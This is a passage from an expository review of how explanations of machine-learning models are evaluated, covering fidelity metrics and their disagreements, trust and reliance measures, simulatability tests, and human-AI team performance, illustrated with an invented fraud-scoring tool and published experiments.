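To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. They rated all the statements well except one about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people.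 The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. It therefore provides little evidence on whether the scale can separate two competent explanations of the same fraud score.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 explanations of how a different input would have changed the outcome. Ratings of feasibility, completeness, trust and most other qualities rose and fell together, so people may largely have been reporting one overall impression. Complexity was an exception. People were most satisfied when an explanation was neither too simple nor too complex, which suggests that compactness helps only up to a point.

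Neither instrument can measure fidelity, because the people answering don't know what the model computed. Nauta and colleagues also cite critics who say that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations over ones that describe the model better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found no metric that consistently matched users' ratings across datasets, so automatic tests cannot replace those ratings either.

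### What researchers hold constant

In an automatic test, researchers keep the model and the inputs the same and vary only the explanation method. For the fraud tool, they might take one trained model and 5,000 past payments and produce three lists for each payment, one from LIME, one from SHAP and one at random. Every payment appears under every condition, as in a within-subject design, but practice and tiredness can't distort the result.

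The details of the test also have to match. If LIME's list treats the delivery address as one feature and SHAP's splits it into street, city and postcode, removing the top three features deletes much more information for one method than for the other. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods for models that read documents such as forms and receipts. It added up the scores within each word or image patch so that every method was tested on the same units.

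These tests need no participants, so researchers can run them on large numbers of cases. In one task, an incremental deletion test took about three seconds per document, so 5,000 documents would take a little over four hours. ROAR takes far more computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of their datasets and trained five models on each. With thousands of cases, even a tiny difference between two methods can be statistically significant, so researchers need to report the size of the difference.

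The result also applies only to the models and data tested. In the ROAR experiments, the best-performing combinations used plain gradients on two of the three photograph collections and guided backpropagation on the third, a collection of birds. A bank would therefore have reason to repeat the comparison on its own fraud model.

### Whether automatic metrics agree

Researchers can choose among dozens of metrics, but an older study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues found that these often rank explanation methods differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the study found that several popular fidelity metrics were only weakly correlated, and that the method ranked best by one metric was often ranked worst by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports similar disagreement between ROAR, ROAD and tests that delete or insert pixels.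 It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics.

Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement when they compared 17 metrics across eight datasets and four models. Several fidelity metrics ranked the explanation methods in much the same order, but three of these metrics remove features in order of importance, so they may agree partly because they share the weaknesses of deletion. Occlusion performed best overall. It covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, which is so similar to a deletion test that it can be expected to do well on one.

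Two of the metrics showed no correlation with any other fidelity metric, and Saifullah and colleagues call them unreliable. One was infidelity, for which researchers disturb the input, use the explanation's weights to predict the change in the output, and average the squared errors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares infidelity with a new metric that turns explanations into a predictor and tests that predictor on new data. But when the model and data were held constant, the new metric had a rank correlation of 0.433 with infidelity, almost as high as its 0.452 with a well-established deletion metric. Infidelity may therefore have failed only on the documents that Saifullah and colleagues used, or only in their version of the metric.

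Differences in settings account for some of the conflict. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) argues that results from different papers can't be compared reliably because the papers use inconsistent replacement values, datasets and thresholds. Standard settings would reduce the disagreement but not remove it, because some metrics measure different things.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when researchers remove the listed features, as in the deletion test, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only the listed features, and a smaller fall is better. An invented case shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. List A names the three features from the deletion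 example, and list B names three others.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the complete payment | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score without the listed features | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Score with only the listed features | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

List A does better on comprehensiveness and list B on sufficiency, and both measurements are correct. This could happen if the features in list A raise the score only for large orders. Removing them then lowers the score a lot, but keeping only them raises it little, because the order amount is removed along with the other features.

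Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful to the model" is an incomplete instruction, and that researchers must complete it by considering what the explanation is for. If the analyst wants to know which facts to check before she blocks a payment, comprehensiveness seems more relevant. If an auditor asks whether the stated reasons would have been enough by themselves, sufficiency seems better. The purpose doesn't always settle what "faithful" should mean, though. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

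*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to use several metrics and report where they disagree. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) likewise argues against relying on fidelity metrics alone. Even several scores may not show whether any of the explanations is good enough to use because, as the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out, few metrics come with a threshold for good quality. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes giving every metric a standard description of its assumptions, its known failures and the ways a method could score well without being any better, which for ROAR would have to include blurring.

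## Measuring a single concept: trust or understanding

An accurate list of reasons may not change the fraud analyst's trust in the model or teach her anything about how it works. Trust and understanding are states of a person, so researchers need participants to measure them and can't calculate them from the explanation. They also have to separate the concept they are measuring from whatever usually accompanies it, such as the accuracy of the advice or the analyst's general opinion of computers.

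Suppose two groups of analysts see the same 100 fraud scores, one group with the lists and one without, and then rate how much they trust the scores. The advice is right on 80 payments in both groups, so accuracy can't explain a difference in trust. Learning after each payment whether the advice was right might affect the analysts' trust far more than the lists do, so researchers may prefer to withhold that feedback.

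Some researchers simulate the model. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experiments on trust, calls this a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. Participants use what looks like a working AI, but the researchers have chosen its outputs in advance. This lets the researchers fix its accuracy at exactly 80%, for example, or lower it halfway through. However, the results don't apply to LIME, SHAP or any other real explanation method.

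### What people trust

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A customer may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Visser and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, a property of the system that would justify trusting it. People often trust untrustworthy systems, so a high trust rating isn't evidence that a tool is good.

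Trust also requires that the person has something to lose, as an analyst does when her mistakes cost her employer money. A volunteer who judges invented payments for a fixed fee has nothing to lose, so his answers to a trust questionnaire may only be a guess at how accurate the tool is. Sperrle and colleagues found that many of the experiments they reviewed were about recommendations or social media feeds, where little was at stake.

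Of the 21 studies in their review, 15 measured trust in the model, but only three of the 17 that included explanations measured trust in the explanation. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether trust in the model fell because analysts believed the lists or because they didn't.

A question about trust can also concern one decision, one tool or AI in general. Researchers would ask the fraud analyst about these at different times:

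- **One decision:** "How likely is it that the advice on this payment is right?", after each payment.
- **The tool:** "Can you trust the fraud scores?", after all 100 payments.
- **AI in general:** "Do you usually trust automated systems?", before the study begins.

An analyst who trusts all software will probably give the tool a high rating with or without the list. Researchers can allow for this by asking about her general attitude beforehand, which is especially useful when each group has only a few analysts. Asking her about trust repeatedly during the study can show it falling after an obvious error and recovering later, which a single questionnaire at the end would miss.

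Visser and colleagues argue that researchers should measure distrust separately from trust, because low trust is not the same as high distrust. An analyst might rely on the scores for most payments but suspect that the model misses a certain type of fraud, and check those payments herself. On a single scale from distrust to trust, she might score in the middle, the same as a colleague with no opinion. The idea is plausible, but Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little to test it.

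According to Visser and colleagues, many studies assume that explanations should increase trust, although a good explanation of a bad model should lower it. The usual aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. Researchers can test for it by varying the model's accuracy and checking whether trust changes with it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large experiments that did this with models of different stated and observed accuracy. They measured how much people said they trusted the model and how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

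### Trust questionnaires

Mangold and colleagues found 28 trust questionnaires in their review, but researchers had at least partly validated only four of them. Validation includes checking that a questionnaire's questions measure the same thing and that its scores vary in the ways trust should. For example, people who have just watched a tool fail should usually score lower than people who have watched it succeed.

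It is easier to check that a questionnaire's statements are consistent with each other than to check that they measure trust. Schemmer and colleagues measured trust with four statements and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Four statements about liking the AI could produce an equally high figure. The researchers adapted their statements from validated scales, but those scales came from studies of salespeople, suppliers and online shops. One statement, "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", suits a salesperson better than a fraud score.

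Mangold and colleagues recommend a trust scale for explainable AI that Robert Hoffman and colleagues compiled from older scales. Other researchers have since validated and adapted it. Mangold and colleagues' definition of trust is less helpful because it covers both attitudes and behaviour, including a willingness to follow recommendations. Under this definition, an analyst who doubts the tool but follows its recommendations because she is short of time could count as trusting it.

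Attitude and behaviour differ considerably in practice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. People who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less.

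### Empty explanations as a control

In a well-known psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

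Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty reasons also work for software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who didn't like salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, such as a statement that the app uses age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The other ten saw empty, or "placebic", explanations, such as a statement that the app needs these details because the algorithm takes them into account.

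| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle group shows that most of the increase in trust occurs without any information about how the app works. Without that group, readers would naturally have concluded that this information raises trust. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend empty explanations as a control, which would serve the same purpose as the placebo lists in the 2022 fraud experiment.

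Eiband and colleagues didn't test their results statistically because they had so few participants. Six people who saw real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty ones. The real explanations may have had some advantage, but chance could easily produce that difference. The empty explanations also weren't completely neutral. One told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the empty group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so this promise may have influenced them more than the word "because".

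For the fraud tool, an empty explanation could be a sentence such as "The score is high because the system found important features in this payment." It should be about as long as the real list and appear in the same place. It shouldn't look absurd, because a bad explanation can reduce trust in a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense. If the control lowers trust, the real explanation will look better than it is.

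### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures of reliance do not depend on whether the advice is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match the advice.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so many researchers count how often people do each. Schemmer and colleagues object that this doesn't separate following advice from merely agreeing with it. An analyst who approves a payment that the model also approves might have done so anyway. They therefore ask participants to answer first, then show the advice and allow a second answer. They ignore cases in which the advice confirms the first answer and calculate two ratios from the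 rest:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = errors corrected after right advice ÷ all initial errors that received right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that received wrong advice.

Researchers need both ratios because a person who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while a person who never switches has the reverse.

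In a new version of the invented example, the analyst judges each of the 100 payments before she sees the advice. As before, she is right on 70 and the advice is right on 80.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer is right | 60 | 10 |
| Her first answer is wrong | 20 | 10 |

The model's advice could correct 20 of her errors and turn 10 of her right answers into wrong ones. She and the model agree on the other 70 payments, and she keeps her answers there. Suppose she reviews one such set without the list of reasons and an equivalent set with it.

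| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right answers kept, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| RAIR | 60% | 80% |
| RSR | 60% | 20% |
| Switch fraction | 16 of 30 (53%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Agreement fraction | 86% | 94% |
| Correct final decisions | 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 | 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 |

With the list, she relies on the model more. She corrects four more errors but gives up four more right answers, so her total score stays the same. Researchers who recorded only her final decisions would conclude that the list had no effect, and those who recorded only RAIR would conclude that it helped.

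With the list, she also can no longer tell good advice from bad. She switches in 80% of cases whether the advice is right or wrong, whereas without the list she switches in 60% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong.

The two sets of 22 errors may not cost the same either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes judging reliance by the gains or losses from decisions instead of by how often people accept advice. If most of the bad advice is to approve fraudulent payments, giving up four right answers could cost more than the analyst's four corrections save.

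### What the ratios show in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's advice, while the others also saw coloured highlights from LIME on the words that had influenced it. The researchers selected the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, which gave each participant many chances to reject bad advice.

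The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average trust barely differed, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlights and 4.40 with them. A study that measured only trust would therefore have found no effect, although behaviour may have changed. Trust was still related to behaviour, since people with more trust followed more of the good advice (a higher RAIR) and also more of the bad advice (a lower RSR).

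In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who saw no highlights switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the relevant cases when the advice was wrong and in 30% when it was right. They seem to have kept their first answer most of the time, whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these figures suggest otherwise. With highlights, the figures were 31% and 39%, so the highlights may have helped people somewhat to tell good advice from bad. The task was very hard, though, and people's first answers were right only about 55% of the time.

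Other experiments have found trade-offs closer to the one in the fraud example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed only features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at rejecting wrong advice, because when most advice is right, following more of it raises the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell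 correct advice from incorrect advice.

Asking participants for a first answer has become standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 asked for a first answer, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect is one reason for the low RAIR they measured. Fraud analysts see the score as soon as they open a payment, so they might follow more advice at work than in such an experiment.

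Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer instead, using records of how people judged the same cases without advice. Researchers could then show the analyst the advice immediately, which would avoid influencing her by asking for a first answer. But they would no longer know what she would have decided about any particular payment without the advice.

### Testing understanding through predictions

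In the nutrition experiment, eight of the ten people who received empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, although the app had given them no information about it. Sperrle and colleagues complain that studies barely distinguish reported understanding from understanding demonstrated in tasks and quizzes. Most researchers in Mangold and colleagues' review also used questionnaires to measure understanding, and only five of the 18 questionnaires were validated. On one validated scale, people report whether it is easy to follow what the system does. An analyst could sincerely say yes and still be wrong about how the system produces the scores.

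Simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's outputs, is harder to fake. The simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest for human-grounded studies include two that test it. In **forward simulation**, the analyst sees a new payment and predicts the model's advice. In **counterfactual simulation**, she sees a payment and the model's advice on it, then says what would have to change for the advice to be different. For example, she might say that the tool would have approved a blocked payment if the customer's account had been two years old. Researchers can check her answer by changing the account's age and running the model again.

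People can do well at forward simulation without understanding the model. In the invented example, the analyst's first answers match the model's advice on 70 of the 100 payments. She could therefore predict the advice correctly 70% of the time by giving her own opinion of each payment. If the model approves 85 of every 100 payments, she could do better by always predicting "approve".

A control group can show how well people do without seeing the lists of features. It should study the same payments and advice as the other group, because people also learn about a model by watching what it does. Researchers can also test everyone on payments where the model is likely to disagree with the analysts. If they leave the lists on the screen during the test, they need to make sure that the lists don't reveal the answer. For example, if a list marks every feature as raising the score, people can easily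 guess that the tool advised blocking the payment.

A different problem with counterfactual simulation is that many answers may be right. If the analyst changes the account's age, the delivery address and the hour at once, the advice will probably change, but she has shown little knowledge of which feature mattered. Researchers can prevent this by letting her change only one feature, or by asking for the smallest change that would alter the advice.

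Quizzes contain direct questions about how the model behaves, such as whether the fraud model uses the customer's name or whether a new account can raise the score by itself. The answers can reveal a particular misunderstanding, such as the belief that the top feature in a decision tree is always the most important. But an analyst may pass by remembering a sentence from the explanation, so a good quiz also includes cases that the explanation didn't mention. Some questions have no single right answer for a complex model, because a feature can raise the score for one payment and lower it for another.

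### Mental models and the size of an error

Predictions reveal only part of a person's mental model, or idea of how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues recommend four tasks for studying mental models, according to *Loss in Value* by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues. People can predict what the AI will do, look back on a task and describe their reasoning, draw a diagram of the system, or explain in their own words how it works. Researchers learn more about what a person believes from the last three tasks, but somebody has to judge the answers.

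Hamid and colleagues used two of these tasks in a study of 69 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an AI play an extended version of noughts and crosses and predicted its next move 17 times over three games. They also wrote explanations of how the AI worked, and the researchers scored these written explanations against a set of criteria. Of the participants, 34 saw the original explanations of the AI's moves and 35 saw a version that the designers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles.

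Researchers usually mark such predictions as right or wrong. On a large board, this treats a sensible wrong guess the same as a ridiculous one, and on a hard move almost everyone may be wrong. Hamid and colleagues instead used "loss in value", which Sujay Koujalgi and colleagues had developed. The AI scores every square as its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing if it plays there. The loss is the score of the square the AI chose minus the score of the square the participant predicted.

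Suppose the AI chooses a square with a score of 40. One participant predicts a square with a score of 38 and another predicts one with a score of −10. Both are wrong, but the first has a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 50. If another square has the same score as the one the AI chose, predicting either gives a loss of zero, which is fair because the AI's choice between them is arbitrary.

The two groups differed noticeably on only one of the 17 predictions when answers were marked right or wrong, but on six when they were scored by loss in value. The researchers traced these differences to a list, added in the revised version, of the AI's five best options for the move it had just made. On three of the six predictions, the game continued much as before, and guessing from the previous list worked well. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the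 list were more likely to pick one of its outdated options. The same explanation improved some predictions and made others worse, which an average over all 17 could have hidden.

The benefit also depended on the person, since the revised version had opposite effects on people with different problem-solving styles on the last of the six predictions. Hamid and colleagues picked out the six predictions by looking for visible differences between the groups, so a new experiment would have to confirm those differences. Loss in value also relies on the AI's own estimates of how good each move is. If those estimates are poor, a participant may have a small loss for predicting a move much worse than the one the AI chose.

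The fraud model can only recommend approving or blocking a payment, so researchers would have to ask analysts to predict its score instead. Suppose it recommends blocking any payment that scores above 0.50, and one payment scores 0.90. An analyst who expects 0.45 and another who expects 0.05 would both wrongly predict that it will recommend approval. The first knows that something about the payment raises its score but underestimates by how much, while the second has missed whatever raises it.

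## Testing the whole system in use

An analyst who can predict the fraud model's score may still make poor decisions about payments. To test whether the tool improves her work, researchers have to let her use it and measure results such as how many payments she judges correctly or how much money her mistakes cost. The analyst, the model, the explanation and the screen all affect these results, so interpreting them depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

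### Four conditions and three verdicts

A full comparison has four conditions. The invented figures from the reliance test already cover all of them:

| Condition | Who decides, and with what | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The analyst, with the payment details | 70 |
| AI alone | The model, with nobody checking its advice | 80 |
| Person with AI | The analyst, with the details and the advice | 78 |
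| Person with AI and explanation | The analyst, with the details, the advice and the list of reasons | 78 |

This one dataset supports three verdicts:

- **The system helps the analyst.** She judges 78 payments correctly with it and 70 without it.
- **The explanation adds nothing.** She gets 78 right whether or not she sees the list.
- **The team falls short of the AI.** The model would have got 80 right by itself.

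All three are true, so quoting only one can mislead. The company selling the tool could advertise the first, while a manager who wants to automate the work could cite the third.

If researchers leave out a condition, they can't draw one of the conclusions. Without the third condition, they might credit the list with a gain of eight payments that came from the advice. Without the second, they would not notice that the analyst makes the model's results slightly worse. The AI-alone condition usually takes the least work, because researchers only need to compare the model's stored advice with the correct answers. But they must use the same payments as in the other conditions, or a difference in difficulty could explain the result.

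Which result matters most depends on the decision the company faces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), use the term "human augmentation" when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. They consider this the right measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They add that a person may be worth keeping if she prevents a few very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

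### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If H is the person's accuracy, A is the AI's and T is the team's, the condition is:

T > max(H, A)

The gain is T − max(H, A). In the fraud example this is 78 − 80 = −2, so performance is not complementary. If the model had been right on only 75 payments, the same score of 78 would have been complementary.

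The possible gain depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. The analyst and the model are both wrong on 10 of the 100 payments, so she could be right on at most 90 by always picking the better of the two answers. She would be right on 82 if she accepted 17 of the model's 20 good corrections and rejected 5 of its 10 bad ones. If the model had been right on every payment she judged correctly by herself, the maximum would have been 80, and no explanation could have made the team more accurate than the model. Researchers can calculate this maximum from the first two conditions before running the others.

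Small experiments are also slightly biased against finding complementary performance. Even if the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in the data, and the team has to beat that higher score.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight tasks on which earlier researchers had tested explanations. On every task, the AI alone had done better than people working with it. In one task, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, people improve simply by agreeing with it more often, so the gain is not evidence that explanations help them catch its errors.

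Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each of the 1,626 participants either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which the researchers had trained further for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. In a pilot study, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the test questions.

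For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote them using a preparation book. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying it.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. This was complementary performance, meaning that the team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. When LIME also highlighted the reasons for the AI's answer, people scored 88%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, every team condition achieved complementary performance, and no explanation improved significantly on showing only the AI's answer and confidence.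 Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the reasons for both answers, highlighting reasons for the second answer only when the AI was unsure, and using highlights chosen by a person, but none of these helped significantly.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw this kind of explanation were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people had judged those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants more cautious. So whether an explanation helps may depend partly on which errors the AI makes.

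The control condition already showed the AI's confidence, so explanations might still improve on a recommendation shown alone. Bansal and colleagues also selected unambiguous reviews and fixed the AI's accuracy. This made complementary performance easier to study, but the results don't show how common it is. In the grid of levels and tasks, these experiments evaluate the whole system, but with lay people and simplified tasks.

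### The two fraud experiments

The fraud experiments of 2021 and 2022 came closer to real use. The company's model was a type of random forest that scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. The company automatically approved payments below 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and rejected those above 617, which made up 3.2%. Analysts mostly reviewed the payments in between, where the model was least certain.

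Both experiments tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works only on models built from decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Possible revenue lost, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
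| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67.3 |

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were 11 percentage points less accurate with the score than without it, a drop that was significant only at their lenient threshold of 10% (p = 0.08). The explanations seemed to recover 5.5 to 8.7 points of this loss, but none differed significantly from the score alone, and the sample had been planned to detect differences of 15 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate these results when they write that the first experiment attributed a significant increase in accuracy to the explanations.

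In 2022, the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or revenue, but two of them slowed the analysts down, SHAP by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Since the company also judges its analysts by speed, Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the explanations had made the outcome slightly worse.

### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues stress two of the changes they made, lowering the fraud rate from 50% to the real rate of 15% and measuring lost revenue instead of accuracy.

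Part of the fraud rate's effect is arithmetic. In 2021, the analysts working without the model caught 36% of frauds and wrongly blocked 16% of honest customers. With the same error rates and 15% fraud, they would have been right on about 77% of payments, close to the 76.6% they achieved in 2022. The same calculation for analysts who saw the model's score gives about 72%, but they reached 82.2% in 2022. The mix of payments can therefore explain why the analysts did better overall in 2022, but not why the score hurt them in 2021 and helped them in 2022.

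Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may do worse on a set that is half fraudulent. This is plausible, but it would apply to every condition in 2021, so it does not explain the reversal by itself. The new option of passing payments to a senior colleague, or chance, could also have contributed.

The effect of the new measure is easier to trace. Using the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed, the share of possible revenue lost is:

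(0.8 × value of honest payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

The 4 in the denominator counts the current purchase plus the later purchases they expected from a satisfied customer, worth three times as much. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy of any condition but also lost the most revenue. They wrongly blocked 8% of honest customers, compared with 12% when they saw only the score, but they also caught fewer frauds. Because each dollar of missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a dollar of blocked sales, the loss from missing more frauds outweighed the gain from blocking fewer honest customers. The difference in revenue was not statistically significant, but it shows how a company could lose money by choosing the most accurate condition.

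The measure of time also depends on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for every payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The score reduced the average time by 28 seconds and the share of payments passed on from 5.9% to 2.2%. The drop in payments passed on accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds, so the time saved would be much smaller if a senior colleague needed only two minutes.

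Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone, so the two papers disagree less about explanations than they appear to. The second experiment used more payments and found differences close to zero. Neither experiment had an AI-alone condition, so they can't show whether the analysts did better than the model. To add one, the researchers would have had to choose a cut-off score within the range the company leaves to its analysts.

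### A missing condition in surgery

A 2018 study by Scott Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience, a system that uses readings from operating-room sensors to predict drops in blood oxygen. Anaesthesiologists predicted these drops from records of past operations, with and without the system's help. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, notes that Prescience, unlike earlier systems, explained which factors had raised the risk.

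The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to figures Bansal and colleagues compiled, the doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the system, while the model scored 0.81 alone.

These figures support two of the three verdicts, that the system helped the doctors and that the team fell short of the AI. They can't support a verdict on the explanations because no doctor saw the predictions alone, which is the flaw that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise. The data don't show whether the whole improvement of 0.12 came from the predictions or whether the doctors would have ignored predictions without reasons.

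Nobody seems to have filled this gap in anaesthesia since. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review by Wang, Song and Wang published in August 2026, found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes during or around surgery. A prospective trial follows patients from the start instead of using old records.

### Results across many experiments

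One experiment covers only one task and one group of people. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and these experiments gave them 370 comparisons.

They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, if analysts' scores typically varied by 10 payments, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of five payments. The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The average experiment therefore had the same pattern as the invented fraud data.

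Results varied widely around these averages. When the person alone was better than the AI, the team usually beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

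Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers give this question less attention. That advice goes further than the evidence, because they compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could also help in some settings and hurt in others without affecting the average. Bansal and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not.

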